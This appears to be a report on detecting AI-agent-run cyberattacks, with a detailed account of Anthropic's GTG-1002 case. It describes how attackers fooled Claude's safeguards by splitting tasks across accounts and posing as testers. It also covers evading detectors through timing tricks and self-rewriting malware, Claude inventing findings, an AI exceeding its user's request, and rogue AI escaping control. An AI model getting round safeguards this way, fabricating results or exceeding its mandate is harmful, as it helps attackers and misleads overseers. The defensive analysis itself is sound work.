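# Detecting cyberattacks run by AI agents: classifiers, early warning and the problem of authorised testing

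## What is an AI-run intrusion, and who is in a position to see it?

In an intrusion, somebody gets into computers or accounts without the owner's permission, usually to steal data, extort money or spy. An intrusion is AI-run if an AI agent chooses and executes most of the technical steps, whether or not a person set the target. Defenders have decades of practice at spotting human intruders and simple automatic tools. When the attacker uses an AI agent, the model's developer (the company that makes the model and serves it to users) may also be able to see the attack. The most capable models mostly run on servers that their developer controls or rents, so an attacker who uses one sends the developer a continuous record of the attack, and the developer can sometimes notice it before the victim does.

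### The stages of an intrusion

This example uses an invented furniture retailer with a web shop, a customer database and thirty staff, but the steps of the attack are ordinary. The attacker begins with reconnaissance, scanning the retailer's internet addresses, and finds that the web shop runs an old plug-in with a known flaw. The attacker gains first access by using that flaw to run commands on the web server. The next step is credential theft, in which the attacker copies the database administrator's password from a configuration file on the server, where it is stored in plain text. The attacker then uses the password to log in to the database server, a step that security staff call lateral movement. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, notes that intruders who move this way, with valid credentials and tools already on the system, may be stealthier than those who install their own remote-access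 software. Finally, the attacker copies the customer table, compresses it and sends it out over an ordinary web connection.

The standard catalogue of such steps is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains and presents as a common language for defenders (MITRE, 2026). It covers attackers' tactics (their goals at a given moment) and techniques (their ways of reaching them). According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for attacks on organisations' networks.

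The retailer's story would be the same whether a person or an AI agent ran the intrusion. MITRE's entry for GTG-1002, a 2025 espionage campaign in which an AI agent did most of the technical work, lists vulnerability scanning, exploitation of a public-facing application, credentials in files, logins with valid accounts and removal of data over a web service. A human team would get the same labels for the same actions. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorted a year of misuse of Anthropic's Claude models by category in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. All 13,873 observed actions fitted a category, but the catalogue had no identifier for an agent that links the stages and chooses its own next step. MITRE has since added AI-enabled techniques, but a list of an intruder's actions will always be a poor guide to whether a person or an AI chose them.

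### Agent and harness

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot scan a network. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the most popular definition of an agent, which is a model plus a harness.

The harness and the model work in a loop. The harness sends the model its context, which contains the instructions, the earlier steps and their results, and is all the model has to work from. The model produces a request in a fixed format, say for a scan of ten addresses. The harness runs the scan, adds the result to the context and sends it back for the model's next request. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, lists four necessary parts: this loop, an interface to tools, a way to manage what enters and leaves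 the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also determines where the record of progress is kept and when the work stops. An attacker can keep that record and the stopping rule on a machine that nobody else can inspect.

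An offensive agent is a model and its harness carrying out steps of an intrusion. Suppose one attacks the retailer, with the harness running on the attacker's computer and the model on the developer's servers. The model outputs a request for a scan, and the harness runs the scan from the attacker's computer against the retailer, so the scan traffic never passes through the developer's servers. The results reach the developer only in the next prompt. The developer and the retailer therefore each hold only part of the evidence from each turn of the loop.

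### How much of the attack the agent carries

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper on automation in security tools, sets out six levels of autonomy, from no tools to full autonomy, which it described in mid-2025 as an aspiration. For detection, it is enough to distinguish three degrees of autonomy.

A model may only advise. A person asks how a flaw works, or asks for a piece of malicious code, and then carries out the attack by hand. Much recorded misuse still looks like this. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues examined, 560 used Claude to develop malware and only 54 used it for lateral movement. (These are accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in detail, so the figures may not hold for misuse that went unnoticed.)

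An agent may instead execute the attack under human approval. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the agent in the GTG-1002 case did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work while people approved the important transitions. That arrangement has spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found that AI executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations it describes, while humans set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

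Finally, an agent may break in without a human attacker because an intrusion helps it complete some other task. Laboratory results show that the technical ability exists. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cite April 2026 tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion from start to finish, though the networks were small and weakly defended. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stated that nobody had reported an end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system in the real world. That was before July 2026, when developers reported that their own agents had broken into outside organisations during tests.

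How much of an intrusion the AI carries out determines what evidence there is to find. When a model only advises, its developer sees questions and the victim sees a human intruder. When an agent executes the attack, the developer sees the commands it runs. When there is no human attacker, the usual warning signs around a customer, such as a false identity or a stolen account, may be missing.

### Three ways to detect an attack

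The oldest method is to match activity against signatures, which are recorded traces of known attacks, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, a network address or a pattern of bytes. Matching is precise and takes little computing power, but it only works if somebody has seen the attack before. Agents make that condition harder to meet. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise its malware and, when they had, modified and rebuilt it until it was no longer recognised.

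Anomaly detection can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, because the defender establishes what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. If the retailer's web server has never requested more than a few rows at a time from the database, a request for the whole customer table at three in the morning stands out. InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* observes that the method is only as good as its statistical definition of normal. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect offensive agents to exploit this by keeping each action below the alarm threshold and by blending in with the legitimate agents that organisations now deploy to run their own systems.

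A classifier is a trained program that scores or labels activity based on its content, here for likely cyber misuse. Developers run classifiers on prompts and outputs. They also use probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) instead of its text. A classifier can flag a new kind of attack because it evaluates the content of the request. It is weaker on requests that are harmless in themselves. For example, a thief and a tester hired by the retailer could both write, "Check whether this password works on that server."

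Most of the established guidance is about detecting intrusions from the victim's side. The standard American text is still NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007). NIST retired a draft revision because the comments on it no longer fitted the technologies or the threats. The 2007 guide lists four classes of product (network-based, wireless, network behaviour analysis and host-based), all of which monitor the defended organisation's own networks and machines.

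### Errors, rarity and delay

A true positive is an alarm about a real attack, and a false positive is an alarm about harmless activity. A false negative is an attack that raises no alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that a detector wrongly flags. NIST (2003) describes measuring false alarms for a specific environment and period, so a rate that a vendor measured on one company's traffic may not hold for another's.

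Even a low rate can swamp a detector when attacks are rare. The base rate is the share of all activity that is in fact malicious, before any detector has looked. Suppose that a developer serves a million sessions a day and that attackers account for 100 of them, a base rate of 0.01 per cent. A classifier catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless sessions. Its analysts receive 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, the genuine share of alarms is

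*bd* / (*bd* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Catching more attacks barely helps here, because even a classifier that missed none would give 100 true alarms among 10,099. Lowering *f* helps a great deal. If the classifier flagged only about one harmless session in 10,500, half of its alarms would be genuine. These numbers are invented, but any developer with many honest customers and few attackers has the same problem. Honest security testers also raise *f* because their work resembles an attack.

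Detection delay is the time between an attacker's first action and when somebody recognises the attack. When agents run an attack, defenders have less time to detect it before it does serious damage. In one criminal campaign that Anthropic disrupted, a breach of a software company went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another case, intruders used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. An alarm the next morning would have come too late to stop either attack, though it might still have protected the next victim.

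### What each party can see

The developer sees prompts, outputs and account activity. It can read the attacker's instructions, which the victim's firewall does not record, and it may see malware being prepared before any hostile traffic reaches the victim. It can also compare accounts. But it knows the victim's network only through what the harness sends back, and it sees only the use of its own models. Anthropic acknowledged in its account of GTG-1002 that its visibility was limited to Claude usage. Account records can also mislead, because criminals steal API keys, the secret strings that let a program use a model at a customer's expense, and activity under a stolen key appears to belong to the key's owner. One hacktivist campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

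The target sees traffic, logins and commands on its own machines. The retailer can establish which tables were taken, and it knows whether it hired anyone to test its defences. It does not see the prompts, so it has to infer that an agent was involved. Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, analysed AI-assisted campaigns in Latin America. In one of them, the operators used batch scripts and the victims' built-in system tools, which a person could have used without AI. The operators also used NextChat, a chat interface for language models, which was clearer evidence of AI, but they ran it on their own infrastructure, where a victim would not normally be able to look.

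The developer is therefore well placed to tell that an agent is acting and badly placed to tell whether the system's owner has allowed it. For the target it is the other way round. Mittelsteadt and colleagues list six questions that detection has to answer, and the division runs through all of them:

| Question | Developer | Target | Body that pools reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or human? | Usually clear, for its own models | By inference | Only if a developer reports it |
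| Within authorised limits? | Has the user's word for it | Knows what it has permitted | Has to ask the target |
| Malicious? | Judges from content and account history | Judges from effects, such as theft | Can compare similar cases |
| Which techniques, which model? | Techniques requested; its own model | Techniques used; seldom the model | Both, if both sides report |
| One incident or a campaign? | Across its own accounts | Rarely sees beyond itself | Best placed |
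| Who is responsible? | Account records, unless stolen | Addresses and tools left behind | Can match the two |

The right-hand column depends on whether other people are willing to report, and how quickly they do. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say the existing information-sharing bodies are often confined to one industry or one country, while an agent can attack several of each at once. Developers have begun to contribute, and Anthropic gave Verizon, the American telecoms company, eleven months of data on malicious accounts for its 2026 report on data breaches. A yearly report can show that attackers' habits are changing, but it arrives too late to interrupt an intrusion that lasts three hours.

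## What did the first documented AI-run espionage campaign show about detection?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. It traced the activity to a group it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed, with high confidence, to the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In November it published the case, describing it as the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Almost everything publicly known about how the campaign was detected comes from Anthropic.

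### Who did the work

The operators first built a harness in which Claude directed other instances of Claude. The harness connected to ordinary hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the harness and that this was the hardest part of the operation. Once it was built, an operator could enter a target and press a button.

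Anthropic gives timings for two parts of the work. In the first, the agent spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing and testing code to exploit it, and then breaking in and looking around. A person spent two to ten minutes reading the agent's findings and approving the break-in. In the second, the agent spent two to six hours on a victim's database. It logged in with stolen credentials, extracted account details, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the results and sorted them by value to a spy. A person then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take. Human review took about 1 to 14 per cent of the time in these two examples.

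Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, leaving people with perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. Klein's description in SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) suggests how those decisions appeared to the developer, with operators typing things like "Yes, continue" and "Are you sure about that?" They had reason to ask, since Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work. A developer who examined only what people typed would have learnt little from such messages.

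### What hid the campaign

The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as checking a credential, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and no instance received the wider plan. The operators also posed as employees of security firms who were testing defences. The group relied on standard open-source scanners and password crackers and wrote little malware, so a signature for its tools would also have matched authorised testers.

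Splitting the work across accounts made the pattern even harder to see. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, described this to Congress in December 2025. According to his prepared statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the attackers used many accounts, each with its own instance of the model doing parts of the attacks on different targets. An analyst who read every message in one account would therefore have seen only part of the campaign. Graham also said the attackers routed their activity through a network that concealed where it came from.

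At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request for help finding vulnerabilities should raise an immediate flag. That rule would probably have flagged GTG-1002 early, but it would also have flagged programmers checking their own code and every hired tester.

### What gave it away

Anthropic's November report explains the detection only briefly, saying that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered it. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic runs several automatic systems that look for suspicious activity, including cyber classifiers and YARA rules, which are patterns that analysts write to recognise known malware. One of these systems raised an alarm, and people began to investigate immediately. He did not say which system it was.

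That leaves at least two readings of "sustained". Anthropic's system may have added up activity over time and recognised a campaign, or it may have judged each request separately and missed nearly all of them, but flagged a few because a fast, persistent agent gave it thousands of chances. For illustration, suppose a detector has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of flagging each disguised request. The probability of at least one alarm over *n* requests is then 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 95 per cent after 3,000 requests. The public account fits either reading, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic could recognise a campaign from its overall shape.

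The report also contains two observations about the traffic that did not trigger the detection but that Anthropic used afterwards to show that an AI had been working by itself and not merely giving advice. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could have matched. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen information and not writing explanations for a person to read. Both observations are reasonable evidence of automation but not of crime, because a legitimate programming agent can also work fast, read a great deal and write little. The request rate also needs care because Anthropic first published it online as thousands of requests per second and corrected it the next day.

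The human operators also left traces. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday, and Graham mentioned lunch breaks. Anthropic used these habits to help identify the attackers. They also fit its description of an agent that had to wait for a person's approval at the important steps.

The November report contains no figure for the time between the first misuse and its detection. Graham later told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' "first confirmed offensive activity". That period starts with the first attack Anthropic could confirm, so any earlier preparation may have gone unnoticed for longer.

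Two weeks is a long time compared with how fast the agent worked. The two parts of the attack that Anthropic timed took between three and ten and a half hours in total, including human review. An intrusion that went well could therefore get from the first scan to a stolen database in one or two working days, and the framework worked on several targets at once. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, calls two weeks fast for such a complicated case but argues that the attack moved far faster than its detection. He relies on the uncorrected figure of thousands of requests per second, but his argument still holds at a few per second.

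He is less convincing when he claims that the targets never saw the opening stages because these happened inside Anthropic's systems. The agent could research flaws and write exploit code there, but its scans had to reach the targets' networks, where logs could have recorded them. Anthropic did not say in its report whether any target had noticed.

### The response

During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as its staff identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data. Because Anthropic did not ban all the group's accounts at once, some may have remained usable for days after it first detected the activity.

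A ban also only cuts off the attackers' access to the model. In the database example, the agent had created a hidden account, and Anthropic found evidence that the operators had given other teams their access to victims' systems after achieving their aims in the first intrusions. Only the victims could shut off that access, so warning them was an essential part of the response.

Anthropic then improved its cyber-focused classifiers. It also announced that it was "prototyping" early-detection systems for autonomous attacks and developing new ways to investigate large, distributed operations. A month later, Graham still described the early-detection work as prototyping. Neither he nor the report explained what the prototypes examine, how early they raise an alarm or whether they would have caught GTG-1002 sooner.

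Anthropic's report gives no error rates for its classifiers, before or after the improvement. A developer can make a classifier catch more attacks by setting it to flag more activity, but this also produces more false alarms. Without the rates of missed attacks and false alarms, an outsider cannot tell whether the classifiers became better at distinguishing attackers from honest users or only flag more activity from everyone. The discovery of one campaign also doesn't show how many others went unnoticed.

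### The dispute over the report

Many security researchers first objected that the report left out indicators of compromise, the traces from which signatures are made. Investigators usually publish these so that other organisations can search their own records. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that without indicators nobody else could find out whether GTG-1002 had attacked them too. A security specialist who writes as djnn complained in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* that outsiders could verify very little of the report and that it gave response teams no way to identify an AI agent on their networks.

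A month earlier, the security company Volexity had shown that more openness was possible by publishing a report, with indicators, on another group with suspected links to China. According to The Stack, Volexity concluded from the nonsensical decisions, the tempo and the variety of the campaigns that the group used language models.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Graham confirmed under oath that the company had taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI developers. This answers the suspicion that no indicators existed, and it gave partners something to search for. It does not help organisations outside those agreements, so Murray's objection still holds.

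Anthropic may have had no good advice to publish on how to recognise an agent on a network. Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace told SecureWorld that code behaves the same way inside a victim's systems whether a person or an AI wrote it. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all standard and that detections for them already existed. If he is right, the report was of little use to defenders, but their existing tools had a fair chance of catching the intrusions.

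Anthropic also had something to gain from the story. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security specialist Daniel Card called the report a marketing stunt. These criticisms have some merit. The report recommends AI for defence, which Anthropic sells, and Graham used the case before Congress to argue for restricting chip exports to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors. But LeCun had an interest too, since Meta published open-weight models, and he did not identify a false statement in the report in his remarks in The Stack. Anthropic also made unflattering admissions: attackers had fooled its safeguards and used its product to rob real organisations, and the product had made up results. Anthropic's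 interest in the story is a good reason to want independent confirmation, but a weaker reason to think the campaign never happened.

The third dispute is over how much of the work the AI did. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, saw "a hybrid model" in which people directed an AI that coordinated the tools. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, noted that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, which standard tools could have done, or how often people had to step in. Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent does not settle the dispute, because Anthropic does not define its unit of work, and a count of tasks would give a routine scan the same weight as the choice of a target. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes the weeks or months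 of human labour that a framework like this may need.

Klein largely conceded the point, telling CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", but he maintained that one operator had been able to do the work of about ten people. Even on that more modest claim, the campaign counts as an AI-run intrusion. Anthropic still had to detect a long series of technical actions passing through its model with very little human text around them.

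Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group with access to private models would choose a well-monitored American one. She suggested that the attackers wanted Anthropic to notice them, as a message to Washington. If so, their discovery would be a poor guide to the chances of catching a group that wanted to stay hidden. But her theory fits badly with the concealed network, the many accounts and the false identities. Graham's simpler explanation is that the group used Claude because it was among the most capable models available.

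Later evidence has made the account more plausible but has not independently confirmed it. MITRE's ATT&CK entry for the campaign provides the list of techniques that djnn had found missing, but it adds no indicators. It cites the same reference for every technique, in wording close to Anthropic's, and calls the group's Chinese connection only "likely". The UK AI Security Institute's simulated intrusions in 2026 support the claim that such an attack is technically possible.

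Similar campaigns followed. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each used AI to sustain attacks on multiple victims, on a scale that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. These cases make the account of GTG-1002 seem less exaggerated, although they too come from Anthropic's own records.

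## Which signs separate an AI-run attack from a human one?

Anthropic concluded that GTG-1002 used an agent partly because no human team could have sent requests so fast. Defenders have since suggested other signs, from round-the-clock activity to absurd mistakes. A useful sign has to be more common in agents' attacks than in either human attacks or harmless work. Suppose 90 per cent of agents' attacks run overnight, but so do 60 per cent of harmless automated jobs. Overnight activity then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.5, which hardly helps if one session in ten thousand is malicious.

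| Sign | Who can observe it | Why an agent would show it | Harmless activity that shows it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Developer, from request times; target, from gaps between commands | It needs no time to read, type or look things up | Scripts, scanners, programming agents |
| Many targets at once | Developer, across accounts; a body that pools reports; seldom a single target | Copies of it can run side by side | Security firms testing several clients |
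| Lack of rest | Both, from timestamps | Software does not sleep | Overnight backups, staff in other time zones |
| Breadth of technique | Developer sees what the attacker requests, target sees what reaches it | The model knows many techniques and can cheaply try another | Penetration tests, vulnerability scans |
| Varied order of steps | Anyone who can compare several attacks | It picks each step from the last result | Administrators tracing a fault, programming agents |
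| Odd choices | Both; the developer may also see the agent's stated reason | It misreads the task or repeats a pattern from its training data | Beginners, faulty scripts, confused legitimate agents |
| Invented findings | Developer, by comparing claims with tool results; target sees at most some failed attempts | Models can produce plausible but false statements | Legitimate agents' errors, mistyped passwords |

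### Speed, scale and lack of rest

High speed shows that software is at work, but it is harder to tell an agent from an ordinary script. In *Fingerprinting AI Attacks*, which gives the view of the security vendor LimaCharlie, Ballmer (2026) writes that a person takes minutes over reconnaissance, a script takes seconds, and an agent falls somewhere in between. A script issues commands at regular intervals, while an agent issues them in quick bursts, with pauses while the model processes the results.

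Attackers can disguise their timing. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect AI systems that have slipped out of human control. It draws on interviews with 14 experts, and the three who were asked about behaviour all doubted that timing could be the main sign. A cybersecurity practitioner described an old contest in which attackers added random delays, because perfectly regular timing had given their tools away, and defenders then tried to recognise the randomising algorithms. A researcher who models threats expected a rogue AI to work in the daytime and pause overnight. An AI safety researcher thought that an agent without a deadline might need no disguise, since it could split a large task into ordinary steps whose timing would look human anyway.

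However, an agent that waits as long as a person would loses its speed advantage and gives defenders hours more to respond.

Attackers can hide continuous activity just as easily, so Bollinger and colleagues rate it as a sign of low value. An agent may also work only during office hours even when nobody is trying to disguise it, as GTG-1002's did, probably because it had to wait for its operators' approval.

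Simple malware also attacks thousands of targets at once, but it does the same thing to each. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that a single signature or software fix can therefore stop all of those attacks. They expect agents to tailor each attack to its target, so the sign to look for is one operator running many different intrusions at the same time. A victim who sees only one of the intrusions can't detect this pattern.

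Speed, scale and lack of rest tend to appear together because they all result from the attacker's use of software. Together they are therefore weaker evidence of an attack than three independent signs would be. Three independent signs, each three times as common in agents' attacks as in harmless work, would multiply the odds of an attack by 27. A company's own programming agent may also be fast, work overnight and handle many systems at once. Once a defender has inferred from one sign that software is at work, the other two are little help in judging whether it is hostile.

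### Breadth, thoroughness and order

The three experts put most trust in signs found in what an attack produces. The practitioner said that human attackers have limited time and energy, so they do the minimum. A person might disguise one function in a piece of malware and rename a few variables, while an autonomous AI might disguise all of the code. He would expect that thoroughness only from a state. He and the safety researcher also suggested looking for a mismatch between means and ends, such as an extremely sophisticated attack on a trivial target.

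In at least one real attack, an AI did more than its user asked. *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, a report by the industrial security vendor Dragos, describes an unidentified attacker who used commercial AI against 11 Mexican government organisations and a municipal water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos found that the AI had identified a neighbouring network for controlling physical equipment, although the attacker's prompts had not mentioned industrial systems.

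The experts were mainly asked to distinguish an AI acting on its own from a person misusing one. An agent would probably be just as excessively thorough if a criminal had handed it the whole job, so thoroughness may indicate that an agent is at work but not whether a person sent it. Authorised testers are also thorough, because their clients pay them to be.

The threat researcher proposed a less obvious sign of an AI-run attack, the lack of a trail on criminal marketplaces. Human attackers often buy stolen passwords or tools, which may appear on these marketplaces before an attack. An agent that carries out every step itself would leave no such trail. But an investigator may also find no trail because they looked in the wrong marketplace, or because a human intruder stole the password directly.

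The order of an agent's steps depends on what it finds, so it can change from one attack to the next. According to Ballmer, rules that look for a fixed sequence work poorly against agents. The attack's code can change as well. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google documented in 2025, which included a prompt telling a language model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour.

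The target of a single attack sees only the route that attack took, and cannot know that the next one would have taken another. Ballmer suggests that the target look instead for a series of failures followed by a successful change of approach, all at machine speed. This test is more practical, but a legitimate agent repairing a broken server could leave a similar record.

### Odd choices and invented findings

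An agent may also do things that make no sense for an attacker. The safety researcher gave the example of an AI that tried to submit fabricated research to an open-source repository, which he thought no rational human attacker would do. He suspected that the first rogue AIs might behave strangely, replaying patterns from their training data instead of planning efficiently as defenders imagine. But a single strange command could equally come from a beginner or a faulty script.

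The AI's developer is best placed to spot findings that the agent invents. If a login tool returns "access denied" and the agent then reports that it has a working administrator password, the developer can see both messages. The target sees only a failed login, like the ones its own staff cause every day.

Blunders may not remain a reliable sign of an AI-run attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that AI-written reports of imaginary flaws flooded programmes that pay people to find software bugs in 2025, but that the problem appeared to be gone in 2026. By then, the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than before AI. Reporting a bug is a much narrower task than running an intrusion, but the change suggests that a detector built around blunders would increasingly miss attacks run by the best models.

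### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's study of misuse of its Claude models gives some evidence on whether breadth is a useful sign. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to map to the ATT&CK catalogue. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The team summarised each account's activity, then extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 distinct techniques and all 14 tactics that ATT&CK then listed.

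That is an average of about 17 observations per account, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques per account. Each observation therefore seems to correspond roughly to one technique an account used, rather than to a single command. If so, an agent that scanned a network a thousand times would count about the same as a person who asked once how to scan one.

The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score. It adds up three components: the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Anthropic used addition to keep cases such as an attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim. For that attacker, hypothetical scores of 30 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution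 and 0 for impact would add up to 60 but multiply to zero. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the increase. They also saw a small shift in attackers' requests. Requests to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 per cent and requests for automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while requests to develop malware and other attack tools fell by 12 per cent. The median number of techniques stayed at 16.

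The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to skill. In Anthropic's summary, reprinted in IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The number of techniques was also only weakly correlated with the risk score (0.27), and accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in scores.

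The product an attacker used did not predict risk either. Eighty per cent of the attackers used Claude Code, and those who used only the chat interface, only the API or only the coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. Treating every user of an agentic tool as more suspicious would therefore have helped little, even among known attackers.

The stage at which attackers used AI was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Logging in to other machines remotely, extracting stored passwords and installing web shells (hidden programs that let an intruder run commands on a web server) were three to five times as common among the highest-risk attackers as in the whole sample.

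Part of this result may come from how Anthropic built the score. The score includes points for impact, and an attacker who is already inside a network is closer to causing harm. Guru and colleagues checked for a similar problem with technical skill, which also counts toward the score. When they removed it, the top six attackers stayed in the same order and the rest of the ranking barely changed. The finding about stages needs a similar check.

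A count of techniques doesn't show how an attacker combined them, and GTG-1002 is the clearest example. The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk attackers used a comparable number, and several low-risk attackers used more than 30, yet GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's use of an agent to run its attacks. A person who asked for help with 30 separate tasks over several months would have the same count as an agent that linked all 30 techniques into one break-in.

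Anthropic assigned the score of 100 after investigating GTG-1002's campaign, when it already knew about the victims and the group's suspected state backing. The score therefore does not mean that Anthropic has a detector that would have singled out the group in advance.

The study's sample is also limited to accounts that Anthropic caught. If the company's safeguards are better at noticing requests for malware than a series of small, innocent-looking tasks, malware writers will be over-represented and attackers like GTG-1002 under-represented. The figures also don't cover attackers who used other companies' models. Most importantly, everyone in the sample used AI, so the study can compare more and less dangerous users of Claude but has no human-run attacks to compare them with.

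Outside investigators see much less AI use. According to CNews' *Positive Technologies* (2026), the Russian security vendor Positive Technologies found confirmed use of AI in real attacks for only 10 per cent of the techniques in ATT&CK, twice the share in 2024. Anthropic's 482 techniques are more than half of those that MITRE listed for organisations' networks and mobile devices in April 2026. Anthropic includes requests that may never have led to an attack, while the vendor needed evidence from a real one. But some of the gap probably comes from AI use that leaves nothing for an outsider to find.

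### What ATT&CK does not record

Guru and colleagues list three behaviours that had no identifiers in ATT&CK: linking the stages of an attack, deciding in real time to change course, and carrying out the attack without human intervention. Security teams use ATT&CK identifiers to label their alarms and compare cases. Two organisations can both record that an intruder stole a password and then moved to another server, but they have no shared label for an agent that chose and linked both steps. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that apply across the existing stages, and Anthropic said in June that it was discussing this with MITRE.

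MITRE has changed the catalogue twice since Anthropic did its mapping. In April 2026, MITRE split defence evasion into stealth and defence impairment, which raised the number of tactics from 14 to 15 but did not close this gap. In October, it added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

Rees's guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the new techniques. In prompt injection, an attacker gives an AI system text that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. These entries help defenders describe attacks on AI systems, but they do not identify an agent that is running an intrusion. MITRE's summary of the release does not mention a category for linking attack stages autonomously.

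There is a reasonable case for leaving out a category for attacks with no human involved. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes MITRE as recording behaviour rather than specific tools, because AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but does not change the underlying actions. Most victims would also find the label hard to apply, because their logs may show a login four seconds after a scan but not whether somebody had approved it in advance.

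### Do defenders need new detection rules?

Network defenders disagree about how much these signs matter. The practitioner interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that individual actions in AI-driven attacks had not yet looked significantly different from those in human attacks. He added that he had always used software to carry out his own attacks, even before language models became common.

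Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* argues that defenders need no new detection logic because they can use decoys, which Tracebit sells. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch a decoy, so any contact is suspicious, whether it comes from a person or an agent. Tracebit also expects agents to touch decoys more often than careful human intruders do, because agents try everything within reach. But it concedes that a company's own approved programming agents set off the same alarms.

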